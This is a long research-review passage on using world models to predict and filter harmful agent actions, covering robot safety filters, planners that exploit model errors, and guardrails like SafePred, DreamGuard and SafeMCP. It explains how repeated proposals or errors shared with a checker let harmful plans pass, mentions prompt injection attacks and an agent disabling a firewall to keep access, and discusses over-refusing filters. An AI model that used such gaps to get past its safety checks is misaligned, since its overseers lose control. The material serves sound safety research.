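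In a test of the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. A safety filter that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

Accuracy would have hidden much of this. A simple classifier working from the ordinary camera's images labelled 87.0% of moments correctly as safe or unsafe, but its balanced accuracy was only 62.6%. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes:

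$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the safety label, $X$ is the image, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I(Y;X)$ is how much of that uncertainty the image removes. The result was about 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one. A similar measure for text could show how well the agent's descriptions of past situations distinguish the ones that turned out badly.

To test whether a model that recognises failures can also predict them, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spills were clearly visible on camera, and the classifier identified failures with 99.4% accuracy. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

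Deleting a folder on the file server can create either gap. Once "backup_old" is gone, the folder list doesn't show that it held the only copy of the accounts. If a program crashes because it needed the folder, the crash is obvious, but it could not have been predicted from the list.

Training with extra information can partly make up for not having it later. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures, because the ordinary images still revealed little about the temperature. A language world model might also learn from records that include what investigators discovered afterwards, such as whether another copy of a folder existed. It couldn't determine whether a new folder had another copy, but it might learn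 that making a copy first prevents the harm.

When the researchers set the alarm threshold low enough to stop most spills, the camera-only robot also needlessly refused to pour from an empty bottle in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for the robot with the touch sensor.

### Prediction errors that change a decision

Many prediction errors do no harm because they don't change the agent's decision, but an average still weights them by size. Suppose the cost limit is 2. If a deletion's true cost is 9 and the model predicts 6, the error is 3, but the agent still rejects the deletion. If the true cost is 2.5 and the model predicts 1.5, the error is only 1, but the agent goes ahead and exceeds the limit.

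In *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and Gemma to predict the future positions of objects in simple simulations. They point out that a standard error score averages over every pixel of an image, most of which is background, although a shift of a few pixels can decide whether a car collides with something. They therefore measured the error for each object and separately reported how often a model predicted a safe outcome when the true one was unsafe.

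Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated the effect in a small grid puzzle where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions. The researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions and varied which numbers it affected. One model had a total error of 0.151, all in the irrelevant numbers, and the planner that used it succeeded 97% of the time. Another had a total error of 0.152, mostly in the relevant numbers, and its planner succeeded 37% of the time.

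To capture the difference, they defined decision-relevant prediction error, which compares a rollout of $H$ steps with what really happened:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

The weight $w_j$ is zero for any detail $j$ that doesn't affect the decision. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.84 for the weighted error and −0.25 for the total error. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with lower error always had more success.

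Which details are relevant depends on the task. In a second version of the puzzle, a coloured marker that had been a distraction in the first showed which of two goals was safe and which ended the run with a penalty. A model that often mispredicted the marker succeeded in 97% of runs in the first version but 82% in the second. Another model had a slightly larger total error but predicted the marker correctly, and it stayed at 97%. On the file server, whether a second copy exists becomes relevant when the task limits data loss.

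Average error can hide a model's failure to predict a rare danger, even when it covers only the relevant details. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, yet it never learned that picking up the key means having it. It therefore predicted the door would stay shut, and its planner never reached the goal. In another case, the model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded in only 4% of runs. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring errors at the critical events.

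Their puzzle is tiny, and they knew which details mattered because they had built it. They tried to estimate this from data and failed. For the file server, somebody would have to list the relevant details by hand, such as other copies, programs that use a folder, and legal duties to keep records. The measure would miss anything left off that list.

### Testing a predictor on dangerous states

A useful test for the office server would start with at least 299 independent dangerous cases for each kind of harm where the manager wants a miss rate below 1%. Lost records and service failures need separate sets, because success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. Each dangerous case should also be paired with a safe case that differs only in the decisive fact, such as the same folder with a second copy on the archive server. These pairs would expose a predictor that has only learned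 to flag the word "backup", because it would flag both cases.

To find out why it misses dangers, the researchers can run every dangerous case three times and supply more help each time. With invented numbers for a set of 300 cases, the results might look like this:

| What the system receives | Dangerous cases flagged |
|---|---|
| The usual description | 180 |
| The description with the missing facts added | 225 |
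| The true resulting state, written out | 270 |

If extra help never turns a correct flag into a miss, the system missed 45 cases because facts were absent, another 45 because it predicted the wrong state from adequate facts, and 30 because it didn't recognise a harmful state. In this example, a perfect predictor given the usual descriptions would still miss many dangers. An agent that looked for other copies before asking for a prediction would avoid up to 45 misses without changing the model.

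The labels are the hardest part to get right. Researchers can run a deletion on a copy of the server and see at once which programs stop working, but the loss of the accounts may go unnoticed until the accountant needs them in March. To label the case correctly, they would have to follow it until then or ask the accountant now.

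## How planning seeks out the model's mistakes

A predictor can do well on a fixed set of dangerous cases but much worse once a planner uses it. Researchers pick test cases without looking at the predictions, whereas a planner compares the predictions for many plans and keeps the plan that looks best. Some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them, and choosing one of these is called model exploitation. It happens without any intent when a planner compares enough plans.

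### Why the chosen plan looks safer than it is

Suppose the agent on the file server comes up with 20 plans that delete different sets of folders. Each has a true cost of 3, above the limit of 2, and each frees more space than moving the logs would. The model's predicted costs are right on average, but every prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single plan then has a 16% chance of a predicted cost below 2. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is

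$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 97\%$$

The agent therefore almost always finds a harmful plan that appears to stay within the limit, and runs that plan because it frees the most space. The lowest of the 20 predictions averages about 1.1.

An ordinary accuracy test would find no bias in this model, because its errors average zero over all the plans. But for the plan that looks safest in each batch of 20, the model underestimates the cost by about 1.9 on average. This underestimate grows with the number of plans. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth rate as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$ for $L$ nearly equal plans whose errors have a spread of $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, the average underestimate for the best-looking plan is about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000.

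Decision analysts have called this the optimizer's curse since 2006, and economists know a version of it from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), optimisation can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that none of the usual reasons for trusting such a model (accuracy, stability, good calibration or evaluation on held-out data) rules out gains that exist only in the model, even when the training data come from a randomised trial.

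Underestimating harm is the dangerous error, because overestimating it only makes the agent reject a usable plan. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of constraint violations.

An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one looks best. Lu and colleagues tested this with models that use camera images to predict the results of a simulated robot's movements. Further training reduced the prediction error in all 18 of their configurations, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven. In one of the other 11, which used a cube task, the error fell by 23% but the chosen plans were no better, because training had mostly removed errors that the candidate plans shared.

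With a fixed cost limit, errors shared by all plans matter even when they don't change the ranking. If three plans have true costs of 2.5, 3 and 4 and the model underestimates each by 1, it still ranks them correctly, but the first wrongly appears to be under a limit of 2. A planner with a safety constraint is therefore vulnerable both to errors that reorder plans and to errors that make every plan look safer.

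### Ten attempts to pass one check

An agent can also get a harmful plan approved by making several proposals. Suppose a check misses 5% of harmful proposals, and an agent submits ten of them because each rejection prompts it to try something else. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

After 45 harmful proposals, the chance of at least one miss is 90%. Keeping it below 1% over ten proposals would require a check that misses only about 0.1% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 independent dangerous cases without a miss, ten times as many as for a miss rate of 1%. Limiting the attempts is easier. If the agent has to ask the manager after two rejections, the chance of a miss falls to about 10%. The household agent needed two attempts to get approval to pour water beside a live power strip.

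If the misses are systematic, the 40% figure can be too high or too low. Suppose the check always fails on 5% of servers, perhaps because their descriptions omit the same fact, and never fails on the rest. The chance of harm over ten proposals is then only 5%, but on the affected servers every harmful proposal gets through. Repeating the check doesn't help on those servers. Two independent checks would miss 0.25% of harmful proposals, but two checks that fail on the same servers still miss 5%.

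Alternatively, the check may always miss one kind of command, such as overwriting a file instead of deleting it. An agent may never find this gap if it only rewords its deletions, but if it tries different kinds of command, it will eventually find the gap and can then use it on every server.

The worst case is when the same model both proposes actions and predicts their outcomes. Suppose 1,000 folders each hold the only copy of something, and the model mistakes 50 of them for duplicates. If the check were tested on deleting each of the 1,000 folders, it would catch 950 of the harmful deletions, a recall of 95%. But an agent that runs on this model proposes to delete only the 50 folders it misclassifies. The check misclassifies them too and approves every deletion, so its recall on actual proposals is zero. A second model with the same accuracy but independent errors would approve two or three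 of the 50. With two language models trained on much the same text, the number would probably fall somewhere in between.

### Models that rank plans in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a wrong model can lead a planner to prefer the worse of two policies. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in an environment with transition model $\mathcal{T}$, which gives the probability of each next state. Two transition models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

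$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ could be the real server and $\mathcal{T}'$ the agent's model of it. If moving the logs is better in reality and deleting the backups is better in the model, the pair is exploitable. The definition depends only on how policies rank by value, so a model that exactly doubles every policy's value is not exploitable, while one that swaps two policies of almost equal value is, even if the mistake hardly matters.

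The results leave out two uninteresting cases: trivial models, which give every policy the same value, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all policies identically. They address whether a model can differ from reality in how it ranks some policies without reversing the order of any two.

In every task, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable over the set of all non-stationary policies, meaning policies that may change over time. The proof uses the fact that the value of a mixture of two policies changes linearly with the mixing weight. Suppose policy A is better than B in reality, but the model rates them equally. Since the model isn't trivial, it must rate some policy C differently. If it rates C higher, an agent that mostly follows B but occasionally follows C scores higher than A in the model. If the agent follows C rarely enough, it remains worse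 than A in reality, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order. If the model rates C lower, mixing a little of C into A has the same effect.

The main theorem extends this to policies that don't change over time, provided that the set contains an open set, meaning that some policy in the set can have all its action probabilities changed slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. If a small change to a policy increases its value in reality but decreases it in the model, or the reverse, then reality and the model rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, reality and the model must rank all policies identically. This last step works because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

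Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

However, the planner on the file server chooses from a short, finite list of commands. For wrong reward functions, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under a mild condition, a finite set of options always allows a reward function that ranks some options differently from the true one but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that no such guarantee holds for transition models.

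The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, another in neither, and the third in only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 10, 0, and something between 0.5 and 9.5 that depends on the transition model. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies in the same order. The guarantee fails because no model's ranking can differ from the real one, so none can differ without reversing the order of any two policies. But nobody could exploit any of these models either. For finite sets, the result leaves open how often exploitation occurs, and the paper lists the conditions that would prevent it as an open question.

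### The safe horizon

Since many reversals are too small to matter, the paper also defines a weaker property. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the values of the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models, in opposite directions. This leads to a positive result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. If the server is deterministic, $\delta$ is the highest probability that the model ever gives to wrong results. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count, so it is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. Theorem 2 guarantees that the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable, for any set of policies, if

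$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of one step's full reward or a tenth of it, the formula gives these safe horizons:

| Worst-case model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 steps | 2.0 steps |
| 1% | 11.0 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.1% | 32.6 steps | 10.6 steps |
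| 0.01% | 101.0 steps | 32.2 steps |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model with about a hundredth of the error. The paper's rule of thumb that a horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is safe implies the same scaling.

The bound is tight. Suppose the server earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, and the agent has two maintenance commands. One is harmless and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the server permanently, but the model swaps them. With an effective horizon of 11, always using the harmless command is worth 11 and always using the other is worth 10, while the model gives the opposite values. The gap is exactly 1, as in the table, and grows with the horizon.

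These horizons are harder to achieve than they look, because $\delta$ is the model's worst-case error over all states and actions. If a model is right 99% of the time but completely wrong about one command in one state, $\delta$ is 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps for $\varepsilon = 1$. Language models often mispredict terminal commands, so the theorem guarantees very little for them. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent sees the true state, but the agent on the file server doesn't see it.

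### From reward to a limit on harm

All these results concern reward. A safety constraint limits cost, and the paper doesn't consider one, so what follows for costs is an inference.

The theorems hold for any reward function on the task, so they also apply if the reward is replaced with a cost. If the set of policies is rich enough, a wrong model will then rank some pair of policies in the wrong order of harmfulness, except in the trivial and equivalent cases. But a budget compares each policy's cost with a fixed number, so ranking two policies in the wrong order doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. If two policies have true costs of 0.01 and 0.02 and the model swaps these costs, both policies still stay within a budget of 0.05. A model that halves every cost ranks all policies correctly but lets the agent exceed the budget, as with plan B earlier.

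The bound behind Theorem 2 is more useful here than the theorem itself. It limits how far a policy's value in one model can be from its value in the other. With $h$ for the effective horizon, and costs between 0 and 1 per step, it becomes

$$\big|J_{c,\mathcal{T}}(\pi) - J_{c,\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

A planner that requires the predicted cost to stay below $d - B$ therefore keeps the true cost below $d$, however hard it searches, because the bound holds for every policy. But $B$ can be much larger than the budget. With $h = 11$ and $\delta = 1\%$, $B$ equals 1, so a policy with a predicted cost of zero could have a true cost of 1, twenty times the budget of 0.05. To bring $B$ down to 0.05, the model's worst error would have to be below about one in 2,200, and even then only policies with a predicted cost of zero would meet the requirement.

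Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, address the same problem without relying on order. A policy that satisfies its constraints in training may violate them in a real environment that behaves differently, so they train policies to satisfy the constraints in the worst case over a range of possible environments.

### When more search makes plans worse

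The clearest experiments on model exploitation use visual world models, like those Kim and colleagues tested on robots. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used models that other researchers had released. Their planner samples action sequences, keeps those predicted to end nearest the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. Normally only the final plan is executed, but Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round to count the problems that the planner solved in an earlier round but failed after searching further.

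In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. On a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. During that decline, the plans' predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. Whenever the researchers could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one, the model gave the failing plan the better score.

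The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated the effect of each action, and the planner found actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining the model raised the success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal because those data contained the same mistake.

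A planner can also exploit the step that judges outcomes. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave simulated robots a perfect model of their movements but a reward function learned from people's or programs' preferences between pairs of recordings, so the planner could exploit only errors in the reward function. Harder search cut the true reward by up to 76%, although the learned function agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out preferences. In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in all ten runs. Hard search that started from this policy, using a reward learned from human labels, failed in all 20 runs. An office agent could face the same problem if a language model rated the harm of its deletions, even if its world model predicted every deletion correctly.

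Bakshi and Bose also calculated what a planner can guarantee. Suppose it executes the best-scoring of $N$ plans, with scores $\hat{J}_i$, and knows only that the scoring errors have a spread of $\sigma$ across these plans. Its guaranteed gain over a plan picked at random is

$$\max_i \hat{J}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{J}_i \;-\; \sigma\sqrt{N-1}$$

If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the guarantee averages about +0.2 for four plans, zero for ten and −2.5 for a hundred. These figures assume the worst case, in which the error is concentrated on the plan the planner selects. In practice, too, when the reward was learned from 500 artificially labelled pairs, picking the best-scoring of 16 or more sampled actions did worse than taking one noisy action.

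There is less evidence for language world models. *False Prophets* (2026) tests text-based models as a check on an agent's terminal commands and reports that they fail in up to 95% of cases. This is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary command would go wrong. In one example, the model assumes that a variable contains the path to the agent's workspace, as it would on an automated build server. The variable isn't set on the agent's machine, so the command deletes system programs instead. A planner could exploit such an error, but the example doesn't show how often a planner that compares many commands would select a command with such an error.

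### What the remedies cost

Several remedies make the planner more cautious where the model may be wrong. One is to score each plan with several models and penalise disagreement. Lu and colleagues used three separately trained versions of a model, averaged their scores, and added a penalty for the spread. On a pushing task, this raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single model given three times as many plans to compare reached only 89.3%. The method also made planning slower. On another task, each planning call took 74 seconds instead of 24.

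A cost limit could use the same idea by requiring the average predicted cost plus the spread to stay below the limit. If three models predict costs of 1, 1 and 7 for deleting "backup_old", the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the total of about 5.8 exceeds a limit of 2. If all three wrongly predict 1, the spread is zero and the deletion passes. Averaging $M$ models shrinks their independent errors by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ but leaves their shared errors unchanged. On Wall, where all the models had learned from the same faulty positions, a penalty on disagreement among five models raised the success rate to only 61%, compared with 82% for corrected data. Asking one language model the same question several times would help even less, since all its answers share the same learned errors. Bayesian methods weigh different hypotheses about the world instead of combining predictions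 from similar models.

MOReL, a stricter method from 2020, treats any transition the model is too uncertain about as leading to a permanent failure state, so no plan gains anything by going there. On the file server, any command with an uncertain result would count as losing the accounts. The agent would then refuse many harmless but unusual commands.

This approach also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the predicted states don't provide one. Tian and colleagues tried several novelty scores on plans from problems that the planner had solved at some point. Even the best score was only slightly better than chance at telling failing plans from successful ones, because the planner had selected plans whose predicted endings looked normal. Limiting each action to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on the Wall task from 52% to 37%, but lowered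 the success rate on two other tasks. They also developed a more promising check, which trains a small network to infer the agent's actions between two successive predicted states. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the plan gets a penalty. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and with one of them the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

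The planner can also stay near behaviour that is known to work. The safest method in Bakshi and Bose's tests starts from plans close to the imitating policy and limits how strongly the planner may favour high-scoring plans. The limit depends on an error estimate based on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked by a person. On two robot-arm tasks, the method kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's reward. However, the agent gives up most improvements. With a perfect reward function, search raised the reward on a running task from 412 to 980, and a cautious rule gives up much of such a gain. The method also cannot detect a bias that the learned reward shares with the person who ranks the pairs. For the office agent, staying close to what administrators do may also be unsafe, since their deletions may have been harmless only because they had backups.

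Adding a safety margin is simpler, but too large a margin can increase violations. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, had a simulated robot use a learned model to plan its way to a goal while keeping a set distance from hazards. With no margin, 57% of episodes on the easier task ended in a violation. A margin of half a metre reduced this to 7%, but the reward fell to about a third of its peak. On a harder task with more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. At that margin, the planner more often failed to find a nearby plan that satisfied the constraint, but still had to act.

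Younger's results also show that model exploitation isn't always the main cause of harm. With a margin of at least 10 centimetres, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. The robot had no fallback for these cases, so a more accurate model would have prevented few of these violations.

Planning over short horizons and replanning often limits how far the agent relies on predictions and how much errors compound over a rollout. When Tian and colleagues let the agent observe the result and plan again, success rose from 64% to 70% on the cube task and from 77% to 85% on a navigation task. But replanning only helps if the agent can recover from its first action, and a planner with a short horizon can miss later harm. In one of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, a hopping robot did worse when the planner searched harder, even with a perfect reward function, because planning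 20 steps ahead often missed the fall that came afterwards. Younger found that longer horizons made every planner safer, although each horizon used a separately trained model, which may account for some of the difference. The safe horizon limits how badly a wrong model can misrank policies, but harm can still occur beyond that horizon.

The remaining remedy is to correct the model with real outcomes. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner inside two visual world models of a robot arm that moves a cube. One model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the grasp had missed, and the planner exploited this error. They ran the planner in the simulator, trained the models further on the results, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. Its success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one model and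 from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. The imaginary grasps became much rarer but didn't disappear, and Sommer and Schilling leave open the question of when the planner would start exploiting the models' errors again. Bakshi and Bose likewise found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy they tried.

This remedy requires letting the planner fail, which for an office means running its commands on test copies of the server. The test should use the commands that the planner selects after comparing its options, because a random sample would reveal few of the mistakes that matter. After each retraining, the planner will select different commands, so the test must be repeated with those.

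## Filtering actions by their predicted consequences

A correct prediction prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. The most common way to ensure this is a predictive guardrail that blocks harmful actions before they run. Research groups built several such filters in 2026 and reported large gains in safety. But a filter can make an agent safer by stopping it from doing much, so a safety score alone doesn't show whether the predictions were useful.

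### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred is a filter for agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent has no bad intentions but may reason poorly or follow malicious instructions planted in a document or web page (prompt injection). In the earlier example, where an agent proposes changing a whole machine's Python version for one project, SafePred would check the proposal in five steps.

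1. Before the task starts, a language model reads documents about safety, extracts the individual policies and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal.

2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. Here, the new Python version becomes the default and the project runs.

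3. The same model writes a long-term prediction. This isn't a rollout, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable on screens that change unpredictably. It's a short statement of whether the action helps the task, creates obstacles or does something irreversible. Here, system services that need the old version stop working.

4. The model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score $r_t(a)$. With $A_t$ for the proposed actions and $\tau$ for the threshold, the admissible actions are

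$$A_t^{\text{safe}} = \{a \in A_t : r_t(a) \le \tau\}$$

5. If no action is admissible, the world model explains the predicted harm and suggests an alternative, such as installing the new version in a separate environment that only this project uses. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one recorded case, an agent had to write and test a script that makes a machine's home directory read-only. It proposed running the script with administrator rights, which brings up a password prompt. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password", that the login would fail, and that the made-up password might end up in a log. The action scored 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. After reading the explanation, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

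In the experiments, the agent proposed only one action at a time, so the admissible set either contained that action or was empty. In all four cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the blocked action scored 0.8 and its replacement scored 0. SafePred therefore worked as a yes-or-no check followed by advice. Each rejection leads to a new proposal, which is another chance for a harmful action to get past the check. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when the attempts run out, although the agent may then need a safe fallback.

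The risk score covers both harm and failure to make progress on the user's task. In another of the four cases, an agent kept clicking the same button to create a bookmark folder. This was harmless, but it violated the policy about serving the user's goal, so it scored 0.8, the same as an attempt to email the task instructions to a stranger. SafePred therefore corrects unproductive steps as well as dangerous ones, which probably accounts for part of its effect on task performance.

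### What the tests of SafePred measured

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a more recent model, as the world model. They tested the system on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and on WASP, where attackers have planted instructions in web pages. The strongest competitor, HarmonyGuard, is a reactive guard. It checks actions against written policies without predicting their consequences.

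| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policies | OS-Harm: complied and completed | WASP: complied with policies | WASP: complied and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 14.0% | 89.3% | 58.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

With SafePred, the agent complied with the policies in at least 97.6% of tasks on each benchmark. It also completed 97.6% of WASP tasks, 21.4 percentage points more than with HarmonyGuard. (A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks, and task completion on OS-Harm.)

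Most of the safety gain on WASP didn't require foresight. HarmonyGuard raised compliance by 38 points without predicting consequences, while SafePred, which does predict them, raised it by 43. A planted instruction is already in the text the agent reads, so a guard can notice it there. Chen and colleagues class these attacks as short-term risks.

Chen and colleagues designed SafePred mainly for harm that appears later, as in the Python example, but they have little evidence on such harm. They classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent violated a policy in three of the 44 without a guard and in none with SafePred. A general safety prompt also prevented every violation, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. They report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but that figure appears to be for the whole benchmark. The other results imply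 that it completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guard. When they removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell to the unguarded level, but this is again a difference of three tasks and could easily be chance.

SafePred's lead in completed tasks probably comes from its advice. SafePred and HarmonyGuard were about equally accurate at labelling each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, at 90.6% and 89.5%. When Chen and colleagues withheld the advice on the 44 long-term tasks, compliance stayed at 100% but the agent completed only seven.

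In the tests, SafePred also had information that an office might not have. Chen and colleagues extracted the policies from the papers that had introduced the benchmarks, so the world model's policies reflected what the tests would count as harm. The manager of the file server would have to write policies without knowing which harms will occur.

The overlap between training and test data is more serious for SafePred-8B, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained to replace the large one. They had larger models write 1,575 predictions for OS-Harm tasks, trained SafePred-8B on 90% of these, and tested it as a guard on OS-Harm. They set aside the other 10% for validation, but don't report keeping any tasks out of the training data. The result, 94% compliance, therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks. Three models without this training reached 92% to 94% on the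 same benchmark.

SafePred did much worse on other benchmarks. *DreamGuard*, which introduces a competing guard, tested SafePred on four of them, where it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps, it flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones. These tests counted only whether a guard raised an alarm, so SafePred's advice could not improve its score, and researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's system well. Even so, the results give little reason to expect 97.6% safety elsewhere.

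### Other ways to build the filter

DreamGuard uses a small neural network to summarise the run so far as a list of numbers and predict how the proposed action will change them, rather than predicting text. The network then calculates one score for immediate harm and another for risk that builds up over time. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate harm score is high, and puts it on hold if the combined score is high. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests.

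DreamGuard's developers tested it on safe runs, recorded the highest score in each, and set the thresholds so that only a small share of these scores exceeded them. This limits false alarms on similar tasks but doesn't limit missed unsafe runs. On SafetyDrift, which also supplied the training data, DreamGuard flagged 96% of unsafe runs and 4% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, it flagged 77% of unsafe runs and 29% of safe ones.

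Prediction helped DreamGuard avoid false alarms. On a third benchmark, when it scored the current state instead of the predicted one, false alarms rose from 10% to 25% of safe runs, while the share of unsafe runs it caught barely changed. But its predictions are lists of numbers, so a manager can't read them to spot a mistake, such as a wrong prediction about a folder.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes before the agent has chosen an action. It runs on the server that supplies the agent with tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. After each tool call, a language model predicts the next state and identifies the tools that could cause irreversible harm from there. The server leaves these tools out of the next list it offers. The paper describes an agent with administrator rights that disables a firewall to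 keep its access to a machine. If the server withholds the tool for this, the agent opens only the port it needs. The server also blocks any call that the model predicts will lead to an unsafe state. Unsafe states include those from which every available action ends in failure.

Withholding a tool leaves less room for repeated attempts, because an agent can't keep proposing a tool it doesn't have. This design works less well for general-purpose tools. On the file server, the same terminal can move the logs and delete the accounts, so withholding it would also stop the clean-up.

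On the ToolEmu benchmark, SafeMCP raised the safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 with GPT-4o as the agent, while the score for useful work fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and useful work fell from 0.54 to 0.42. However, Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from two of their three test benchmarks, ToolEmu and AgentHarm, and wrote the third benchmark themselves.

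For a guard that writes its predictions out, the best evidence that they matter comes from Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*. They trained one model to do two jobs. It first writes a summary $S$ of what it expects to happen in the rest of the run, and then judges whether the run is safe, using the summary and the events so far. During training, each summary earns the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda\,u$$

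where $\text{Sim}(S,s)$ measures how well the summary matches a summary $s$ of what really followed, and $u$ is the average reward for the safety judgements based on it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a summary has to be both accurate and useful for the judgement.

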